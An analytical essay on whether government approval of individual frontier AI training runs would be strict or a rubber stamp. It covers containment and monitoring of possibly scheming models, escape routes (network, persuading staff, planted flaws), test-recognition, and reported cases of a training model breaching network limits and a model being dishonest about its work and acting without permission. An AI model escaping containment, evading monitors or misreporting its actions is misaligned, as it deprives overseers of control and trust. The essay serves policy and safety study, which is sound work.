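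The $5 billion is also easier to defend in a meeting, because the company can show it in its accounts, whereas the 1 in 1,000 is a judgement that the company's experts will dispute.

Vague standards make this worse because they leave room to bargain. In the same invented case, the developer put that estimate at 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer put it at 1 in 100, which took the run over the limit. Suppose that after some months they settle on 1 in 300, roughly halfway in proportional terms. The total risk becomes 1 in 150,000, which is under the limit of 1 in 100,000, and the run goes ahead. The compromise rests on no new evidence, even though it looks reasonable and neither side has lied. A developer who expects to meet in the middle will open with 1 in 10,000 next time. A numerical limit doesn't prevent this if the estimates used to calculate the total risk are negotiable, and a standard with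 no number, such as "acceptably safe", is even easier to bargain down.

Each approval then becomes an argument for the next. A developer whose last run passed will ask why a similar run should fail, and the regulator can't refuse without implying that it was wrong the first time. If reviewers judge each case against the last one they approved, the risk can rise with each run. If the first run carries a fifth of the permitted risk and each later run is 50% riskier than the one before, the fifth is almost exactly at the limit and the seventh is at more than twice the limit, though no single increase looked large. Reviewers who compared every run with the original limit would catch this if their estimates were precise enough to detect a 50% increase, but not if those estimates differed by a factor of ten.

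Small steps make the evidence from earlier models more relevant, but they also make each refusal harder to explain.

### The rival country

A regulator who fears that a rival country will pull ahead has a respectable reason to approve a weak safety case. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the worry that if the United States paused and China did not, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and eventually pass them, and the danger of rogue AI might not fall because it would come from Chinese models instead. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says China's best models are only months behind America's and that most are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

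The argument has some force, because refusing a domestic run reduces the total danger by less than the safety case suggests if a rival is about to carry out an equally dangerous run anyway. But the rival is just as close whether the domestic run is safe or dangerous, so the argument supports approval equally in both cases. A regulator that treats it as decisive is no longer using the safety case, and its approvals no longer depend on risk.

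It also treats the rival's progress as independent of the frontier, and some of it isn't. Mint describes laboratories training their own models on the outputs of the best ones, a practice called distillation, and says that Chinese developers have fewer chips. If an American run is refused, there is no new model from it for them to distil, so refusal may slow them too, though not enough to remove the worry.

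An international body would remove some of this pressure by covering both sides, but it would also add pressure, because the governments of the few countries with frontier developers would be judging their own companies. If a council of fifteen states needed ten votes to approve a run, two host countries that could each count on four allies would have enough votes between them. Each could support the other's runs in exchange for the same favour, and the other five states' votes would make no difference. Requiring unanimity would stop this trade only if one of those five were willing to oppose both hosts. It would also let each host block the other's safe runs out of rivalry, which would lead back to a halt. No such body exists for AI, so this is a prediction based on incentives.

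### What governments did in 2026

Several public events in 2026 tested how governments behave under these pressures, though all of them concerned access to finished models. Not all of them suggest that approval would be a rubber stamp.

In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give more firms access to its model Mythos, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, and had given it to selected firms through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The company complied, although the government's legal power to insist was unclear. The post also cites the commentator Neil Chilson's warning that informal and arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour the well connected.

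In June the government went further when a Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting off every customer, which it did on 12 June. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that officials feared the models were open to jailbreaking, or being tricked into ignoring their safeguards.

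The restrictions were lifted eighteen days later. The government first let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5, and a few days after that, on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards in the meantime.

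Either a careful regulator or one giving in to pressure could have produced this sequence. A careful regulator would find a fault, suspend access, require a repair, check it and restore access. One giving in would suspend access, face complaints from a large company and its customers, accept a modest change as a way out, and restore access. Since both would have lifted the order, the fact that it lasted less than three weeks does little to show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what standard the models failed on 12 June and whether they met it on 30 June. Mint concluded that the government seemed to make up rules as it went along, using the only lever it had.

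The episode counts against a simple version of the rubber-stamp theory, in which an administration that wants to beat China never refuses anything. Officials took a leading American company's most advanced models off the market within days of their launch. Mint reports that the administration also appeared to make OpenAI limit access to its Sol model.

The suspension doesn't show how officials would treat a proposed training run. They used existing export powers to respond to a known kind of fault in a finished model. According to these accounts, the order limited who could use the models, not what Anthropic could train next. An official reviewing a proposed run has no finished model to test, and export controls on foreign users don't apply to a company training a model on its own computers in its home country.

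EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press-release service's account, quotes Anthropic as responding that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Hassabis also said the handling of the suspension had convinced him that Washington needed a permanent structure.

By its own terms, Trump's June order cannot be read as a basis for mandatory licensing. Hatheway writes that under an earlier plan, discussed in May, intelligence and cybersecurity officials would have reviewed models but might not have been able to stop a release, and a working group of company executives and officials would have designed the procedure. The government's existing testing centre works through voluntary agreements. In late November, according to KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, Trump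 said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify them.

An administration with these priorities would choose the head of any new agency, so its stance is fair evidence of the pressure reviewers would feel. It is weaker evidence of what they would decide, because a statute can partly protect an agency from the White House, and the same White House had twice restricted access to Mythos without a statute.

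### What Anthropic asked for

The October draft bill is more direct evidence of what a developer would want in an approval law. Common Dreams describes it as an industry-created draft that would override certain state AI laws and stop the federal government from blocking dangerous models unless they pose imminent catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, says it is the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted.

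If a law used the same "imminent" test for training runs, a regulator with excellent, independent reviewers could still approve nearly every dangerous run. A model that does not yet exist can hardly pose an imminent threat. Even a run with a 1 in 50 chance of leading to catastrophe a year later might not meet that test, although that risk is 2,000 times the limit in the invented safety case. The government would also have to show that the danger was both near and catastrophic, instead of the developer having to show that the risk was low.

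Bullock said that he agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay, but that Anthropic now has to be judged on its actions. He thinks its lobbying record shows that it wants as little democratic oversight as possible on the way to AI systems that improve themselves. According to him, the company says the bill was a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. To give Anthropic a chance to prove him wrong, he proposed that someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and that the company say publicly whether it supports it.

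Amodei's statements are hard to reconcile with the draft. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes him arguing that AI regulation should follow the example of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. In November he also promised to make advocating his proposals, which would leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections, one of his top priorities as chief executive. That is close to the opposite of overriding state laws. Perhaps he changed his mind after October, or perhaps the lobbyists were pursuing something he didn't want. Bullock's explanation is that the essays don't determine what the lobbyists pursue.

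The draft shows what a developer asked for, and Congress hasn't passed it. It supports the prediction that companies would try to weaken an approval law while it was being written, which may be easier than persuading reviewers one run at a time. It doesn't show whether legislators would agree.

Anthropic also decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to pre-release testing in the United Kingdom. This is a poor test of approval because no regulator had to make a decision. Britain has no AI statute, as Observer points out, so the company could decline without breaking a rule. Under run-by-run approval, a regulator could easily justify refusing a developer that withheld its evidence. The decision is a better argument against relying on voluntary testing, since a developer can opt out at any time, including when the results might be embarrassing.

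British ministers weren't eager to change that in the autumn. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Calling a shortage of data centres a ban is generous. Narayan also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

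### An agency that fears a visible disaster

The best-known research on approval agencies gives a reason to expect the opposite failure. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argued that the agency's authority depends heavily on its reputation with Congress, doctors, scientists, patients and companies, and that its officials act to protect that reputation.

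An agency with that concern has more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a useful one. When an approved drug injures people, there are named victims, newspaper stories and hearings, and everyone knows who allowed it onto the market. Most people who die because a life-saving drug was delayed never learn that it could have helped them. Withdrawing a drug later also means admitting a mistake. So the agency has reason to wait for more evidence, even when approval would be expected to save more lives than it takes.

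The thalidomide case established the FDA's reputation for caution. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States, when it was already on the market in much of Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, while the company pressed her for a decision. Under the law at the time, the application would have taken effect automatically if she had not objected within a set period, which restarted each time she found the application incomplete. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress gave the agency stronger powers.

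Kelsey faced most of the pressures described earlier. She depended on the company's data, the drawbacks of delay were immediate, the danger was uncertain, and other countries had already approved the drug. She held out anyway, so these pressures don't guarantee approval. But she also had the legal power to declare an application incomplete, which would have been much less useful to a regulator under the October draft.

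Carpenter's work suggests that concern for reputation does not always make an agency cautious. In 2002 he found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. When the people waiting can make themselves heard, delay also harms the agency's reputation. Statutory review deadlines later added to the pressure for speed. In a 2004 paper he argued that an approval agency can end up favouring established firms without being captured by them, because it learns about products over time and responds to consumers. A pattern of approvals for the largest AI developers would therefore not prove capture, since reviewers might simply know them better.

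### Which mistake people would see

For AI training runs, those waiting for approval would be a handful of very large companies and a government worried about China, all much better placed than patients to protest delays. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects a licensing body to face political pressure from both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI. But a company that loses a run can say exactly when that happened and how much money it lost, which is more concrete than its opponents' claims about what might have happened.

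Mistaken approvals also come to light more often for drugs than for training runs. A drug that kills 1 in 1,000 users will kill about a thousand people if a million take it, so the mistake almost always becomes apparent. Dangerous training runs usually end without incident, so the agency could approve hundreds of runs that each carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster and have a good chance of never seeing one. It would then take its record as evidence that its standards were strict enough. Carpenter's mechanism works only if failures occur often enough to frighten officials.

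Correct refusals could even look like mistakes. Suppose an American regulator refuses twenty runs, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, under a limit of 1 in 100,000. Foreign developers then carry out twenty equivalent runs. There is a 98% chance that all of them are harmless. Critics would say that the regulator had been wrong every time, and it would have almost no evidence that its refusals were correct. The FDA faced complaints about drugs that Europeans could buy first, but it could also point to the harm thalidomide had done abroad.

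Smaller disasters can change this quickly. The British government saw no need for a bill in October 2026, but in December it was promising major safeguards before the G20 summit that it will host next November. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributes the change largely to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the country's AI Security Institute. The attack was visible, and it hit the government itself. The Week also warns that the prime minister's timetable could slip, and a pledge to introduce safeguards doesn't show that the government would refuse to approve a training run.

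A regulator that had been through such an episode would probably be strict about anything likely to cause another. It would question developers closely about network connections, hacking ability and stolen weights, and it might refuse safe runs that resembled the one that went wrong. Some of that caution would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, since better containment helps against many dangers. But an AI system that schemed would cause no embarrassing incidents while it hid its scheming well. A regulator that based its caution on past incidents would therefore be least cautious about that danger, and its strictness elsewhere could make its approvals look more reliable than they were.

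## The case that approval can be real and still be granted

Both criticisms start from the fact that nobody can tell before training whether a new model will be aligned, meaning that it will pursue the aims its developers intended. Defenders of run-by-run approval can accept this because they think a safety case for training doesn't require that knowledge. A scheming model is dangerous only if it can act on its aims, and the developer decides what the model can reach during training. So the developer can concede that the model may scheme, and argue that staff would contain it, notice what it was doing and stop it before it did irreversible harm.

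### A case that allows for scheming

Such a case has to cover every way a model in training could affect the outside world. The model could escape through the network, persuade an employee to help it, or plant a flaw in code or training data that the company uses after the run. A thief could also steal its weights. Cutting the data centre off from the internet blocks most network escapes but does little to prevent theft, persuasion or planted flaws, so the developer also needs strong security, limits on who may talk to the model, and checks on anything the model writes before anyone uses it.

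Tests can support the claim that the barriers hold. In the invented safety case, the reviewer doubted the claimed 1 in 1,000 chance that monitoring and containment both fail, because the hired attackers were human. Suppose the developer replaces them with its strongest AI models, which make 500 attempts to get out and fail every time. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts). To support 1 in 1,000 by this test alone, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts with no escapes. The attackers also have to be as good as the model in training, and an attacking model that schemes might not try its hardest.

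Monitoring helps because a serious attempt usually takes many steps. Suppose a model needs ten suspicious actions to copy itself out of the data centre, and the monitors catch half of them. If each catch is independent, the model gets through unnoticed about 1 time in 1,000. If a trick that hides one action hides them all, the model gets through half the time. The developer therefore has to show that its monitors fail in different ways. For example, one might read the model's written reasoning while another looks only at network traffic.

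The power to stop a run does little good if nobody uses it in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. But according to Sanders' office, OpenAI didn't notice the July breach for nearly two weeks, so almost all of the delay came before anyone could have given the order.

Containment also helps when a regulator wants evidence that only the forbidden run could supply. If the regulator lets a developer train a model behind barriers, both can study it there before deciding whether to trust it with anything. Pretraining is easier to approve on these grounds than reinforcement learning, which needs the full argument for containment. A model that only predicts text takes no actions, and the main danger during pretraining is theft of the weights.

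A model that never leaves a sealed data centre earns nothing, though, so the developer will soon ask to let its staff use it, and then its customers. It will then need evidence that the model is aligned, which Greenblatt doubted anyone could produce soon. The defenders still gain a way to start the run and learn from it.

They would also keep each step small and fix the conditions for the next one in advance. Before a run begins, a regulator might announce that it may continue past a certain checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) only after 3,000 escape tests without a failure. The developer then can't bargain the condition down once billions of dollars depend on it, and an official who dislikes the company can't add a new condition after the company has met the old one. This offers some protection against both a rubber stamp and a halt, but only if the conditions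 are set at the right level.

### OpenAI's rules for its own runs

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published four texts that develop parts of this argument. The first was a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, issued on 28 September, eight days after a model in training got round the company's network restrictions.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists technical measures for developers. They should use agents and human reviewers to clean up the training tasks, because a model that earns high scores by cheating learns to cheat. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before acting, since a model under pressure from graders might learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. Developers should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop further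 progress if this reaches a set level. They should have checkpoints from current frontier runs attack the sandboxes (sealed computing environments), after analysing the safety of that exercise, and store the agents' transcripts in a form nobody can edit.

The management rules resemble a small approval system inside the company. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the safety case's writer looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security vulnerability, a standing plan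 pauses every affected run.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes a review stricter, but how much stricter depends on how independently the reviewers judge. Suppose each of three reviewers would pass 40% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, all three pass only about 6% of the dangerous runs, while at least one of them refuses 27% of the safe ones. If they rely on the same evidence and colleagues, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and three vetoes may be little better than one. The dissent report is the part of the procedure most likely to make their judgements differ.

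OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The company was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice, so a run that it allowed in October may have gone ahead on documents well short of a safety case.

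OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less sure that the model is aligned. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access to more systems.

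The containment it describes resembles that in the invented example. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes that run on virtual machines, with network barriers around the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through the security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This largely answers the reviewer's complaint about human attackers, although the model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its containment.

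### Perplexity as a limit on ability

The September guidelines start at reinforcement learning, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most surprising new abilities originate earlier, in pretraining, and that later stages largely draw out what is already there. On 22 November he proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other measurements.

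A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To score it, researchers take text that it hasn't seen in training, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The result is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

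Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the log-perplexity is about 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here 2.5, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

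Pachocki published approximate log-perplexities for several OpenAI models. The two middle columns below show the converted values, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
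| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (one unnamed model) | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

The step from 0.76 to the next window is only 0.06 to 0.08, but that is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to get worse as models improve.

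Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold. If a better algorithm keeps a powerful run under a compute limit, the resulting model will still predict text well and so have low perplexity. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems designed the training method, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could bring a large number of pretraining advances as early as 2027. But like any measure of ability, perplexity is available only once training is under way, so a regulator would still need compute or a forecast to decide who must apply.

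Pachocki lists the main weaknesses himself. Laboratories use different test texts and different mixtures of training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses gains made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without changing its perplexity, so a developer could stop pretraining at 0.71, just short of a limit at 0.70, and then make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning. This serious gap in a limit based on perplexity alone is a good reason to combine the limit with approvals for reinforcement learning.

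Log-perplexity also has an unknown floor, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, an invented figure. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. Equal steps on the scale would become larger in practice as models approached the floor, which is awkward for a scheme that depends on small steps.

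Pachocki measured the published figures on OpenAI's internal codebase, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify them. A developer that wanted to stay above a limit on such a test could make its model look less capable than it was by leaving similar code out of the training data. A neutral body could prevent much of this by using a secret, varied test set. Using the same test set for every developer would also make the figures comparable, so this weakness looks easier to fix than the figures' failure to reflect later training.

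### The missing pass mark

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into two principles. The first is that limits should apply to how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the thresholds to be based on perplexity and other evaluations. It wants the criteria for passing the first one to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

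The limits on intelligence are stricter than a safety case, because OpenAI thinks that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Under these limits, a developer could have excellent evidence of good behaviour and still have to wait, whereas the threshold principle lets the developer continue if the evidence is good enough.

The principles give no value for the first threshold, although Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious candidate. They also don't specify how well monitoring would have to work, which is the largest gap in the proposal. If monitors had to catch 99.99% of hidden misbehaviour, developers might be stuck at the threshold for decades. If any improvement on today's monitors were enough, developers would pass the threshold within months, and Westover and Sheffield's prediction of empty approvals would look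 right. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, and InfoCom notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### Why Amodei would slow down without pausing

Altman and Brockman published a few hours after Amodei, who had argued in September for slowing the pace of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names five elements that he thinks any effective law should contain: risk assessment; testing and auditing; embedded evaluators (outsiders with access like that of employees); speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involvement; and pacing the frontier.

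The assessments before training and the safety thresholds that Common Dreams describes bring the plan close to run-by-run approval. But the power to block applies to models that fail tests, so it doesn't by itself let the government refuse a run because its risk assessment looks bad. The government would have to rely on the thresholds for that.

The speed limit is the most specific part. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build the next one. If each model had to wait 90 days before working on its successor, there could be at most about four generations a year, or about six with a 60-day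 wait. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it hardly restricts anything at present, because training itself takes longer than 14 days.

The wait is easier to administer than an approval because it can end without anyone judging a safety case, but that also means it isn't an approval. Work on a dangerous model's successor could start on day 91 unless the agency acted, so the law would allow training by default whenever the agency was slow or unsure.

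Amodei fears that authoritarian states would gain from a pause because, by his estimate, American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Freedom Bunker). A pause would also mean more deaths from disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks carefully built systems would be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

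These arguments rest on Amodei's view that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain each system, rather than being fixed like a roll of dice. Run-by-run approval needs this to be at least partly true. If every run at a given level of ability carried the same risk whatever the developer did, a reviewer could refuse or permit them all without reading the safety cases. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. The dispute is over whether safeguards will also work for much more capable systems, which the record of current models can't settle.

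Some in the industry worry about the regulator instead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading laboratories to write the rules and shut out smaller rivals.

### Three times the companies held back

The defenders can point to cases in which a company refused to go ahead, including one in which it later resumed. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking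 permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This shows that OpenAI's tests can fail a model that the company had spent heavily to build. It is weaker evidence about training runs. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users, and customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. A harder test would be a model with a hidden danger that customers would love, since commercial interest would favour releasing it.

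OpenAI also hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. That is how a review should work if the fault lies in the later training, but repeated attempts raise the chance of releasing an unsafe model. Suppose half of all attempts produce a safe model, and the tests pass every safe model and a tenth of the unsafe ones. A developer with a single attempt releases an unsafe model 5% of the time. One that keeps trying until a model passes does so 9% of the time, and more often if it learns from each failure how to pass the tests without fixing the fault.

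IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. If the halt began at once, it ended around 1 October. OpenAI says it used the time for safety and security work and that the halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

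The episode is the best evidence that a company can use its power to stop and then restart, but it also counts against the containment argument. The model got past network barriers two months after the Hugging Face breach had shown how much depended on them. A reviewer would have trouble accepting the 1 in 1,000 figure for the barriers and monitors together, at least until OpenAI showed that it had closed more than the one hole. Engineers can find and patch a faulty network setting in days, but they would have no such patch if the model showed signs of scheming, and nobody has yet seen how long OpenAI would stop for that.

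Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three that concerned a run before it began. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, Freedom Bunker reports, and also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January wasn't satisfactory. A company that postpones a run without an incident is doing something close to what a regulator would ask of it. But the run hasn't started, and Anthropic will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory progress.

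Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is a strong argument for a rule that binds them all. A six-week delay hurts a company much less if its rivals have to meet the same conditions, so companies may accept more restraint under a common rule than they show voluntarily.

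### Outsiders inside the companies

In all three cases the company that wanted the model also judged it. Embedded evaluators are supposed to correct this, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is almost exactly the material a regulator would need. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether the safeguards would detect it.

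The terms are more restrictive than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. According to Apollo's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it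 expects to deepen the access over time.

These evaluators could make a rubber stamp much harder to hide because they investigate and publish, but OpenAI's own managers hold the vetoes described in the September guidelines.

The internal checks also depend on employees who are willing to object. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had followed the working norms of the time and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures,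 and that a manager insisted the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right about what happened, someone asked to write the next dissent report may hesitate to share a worrying result with an outside expert.

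## Whether the evidence can tell a dangerous run from a safe one

Vetoes, dissent reports and outside evaluators make approval safer only if dangerous runs fail these checks much more often than safe runs do. A small model shows how much more often. Suppose every proposed run is either dangerous, meaning that it would end in a catastrophe if it went ahead, or safe, meaning that it wouldn't. Real runs carry a probability somewhere in between, but two kinds are enough to show the problem. Let p be the share of proposed runs that are dangerous, a the chance that the regulator approves a safe run, and b the chance that it approves a dangerous one. Then:

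share of approved runs that are dangerous = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

The top counts the dangerous runs that get through, and the bottom counts every run that gets through.

As an illustration, assume that 200 of 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous, and that the regulator approves 20% of the dangerous runs and 60% of the safe ones. It then approves 40 dangerous runs and 480 safe ones, so about 7.7% of its approvals are dangerous. That is lower than the 20% among the proposals, but about 30 times Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%. To get below that limit, the regulator would have to approve safe runs at about 100 times the rate of dangerous ones. If it still approved 60% of safe runs, it could approve only about 1 in 170 dangerous ones.

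The ratio of a to b is the likelihood ratio of an approval. The regulator needs a lower ratio when p is small, but nobody knows p for the next frontier run. At p = 3% the regulator needs about 12 to 1, which is where Greenblatt's 13 to 1 comes from.

### One premise behind both criticisms

A regulator can't choose a and b separately. In effect it turns the evidence about each run into a score and sets a pass mark, and raising the pass mark lowers both. The largest possible gap between them depends on how well the scores separate safe runs from dangerous ones. Statisticians often measure this separation by the chance that a randomly chosen safe run scores better than a randomly chosen dangerous one, which is 50% if the scores are no better than a coin toss and 100% if the evidence is perfect.

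The table compares two regulators who have the same evidence. The strict one sets its pass mark so that only 0.25% of the runs it approves are dangerous, and the lenient one sets it so that 95% of safe runs pass. The table assumes that p is 20% and that the scores of safe and dangerous runs follow bell curves of equal width.

| Chance that a safe run outscores a dangerous one | Safe runs the strict regulator approves | Dangerous runs the lenient regulator approves | Dangerous share of the lenient regulator's approvals |
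|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 95% | 20% |
| 76% | About 1 in 20,000 | 74% | 16% |
| 92% | 18% | 36% | 9% |
| 98% | 71% | 9% | 2% |

At 76%, the strict regulator has in practice imposed an indefinite halt, and the lenient one is close to a rubber stamp. So people who predict a halt and people who predict a rubber stamp can agree that the evidence barely separates dangerous runs from safe ones, and disagree only about which error institutions would make. If the evidence is that weak, a more independent or better-funded regulator won't fix the problem, because no pass mark gives a tolerable result.

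Better evidence would help, and so would a lower p. Good containment lowers p by making some runs safe that would otherwise have been dangerous. If it cut p from 20% to 2%, the regulator would need a ratio of about 8 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. At 76%, the strict regulator could then approve about 12% of safe runs instead of 1 in 20,000. This is why the defenders prefer containment, though the regulator would have to judge whether the containment is as good as the developer claims.

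Several weak pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose a test passes every safe run and a third of dangerous ones. If four such tests fail independently, a safe run is 81 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass them all. But if one dangerous model in ten can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, at least 10% of dangerous runs pass, and the ratio can't exceed 10 to 1 however many tests the developer adds. So the strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether the different kinds of evidence can all fail for the same reason.

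### Tests that the model may recognise

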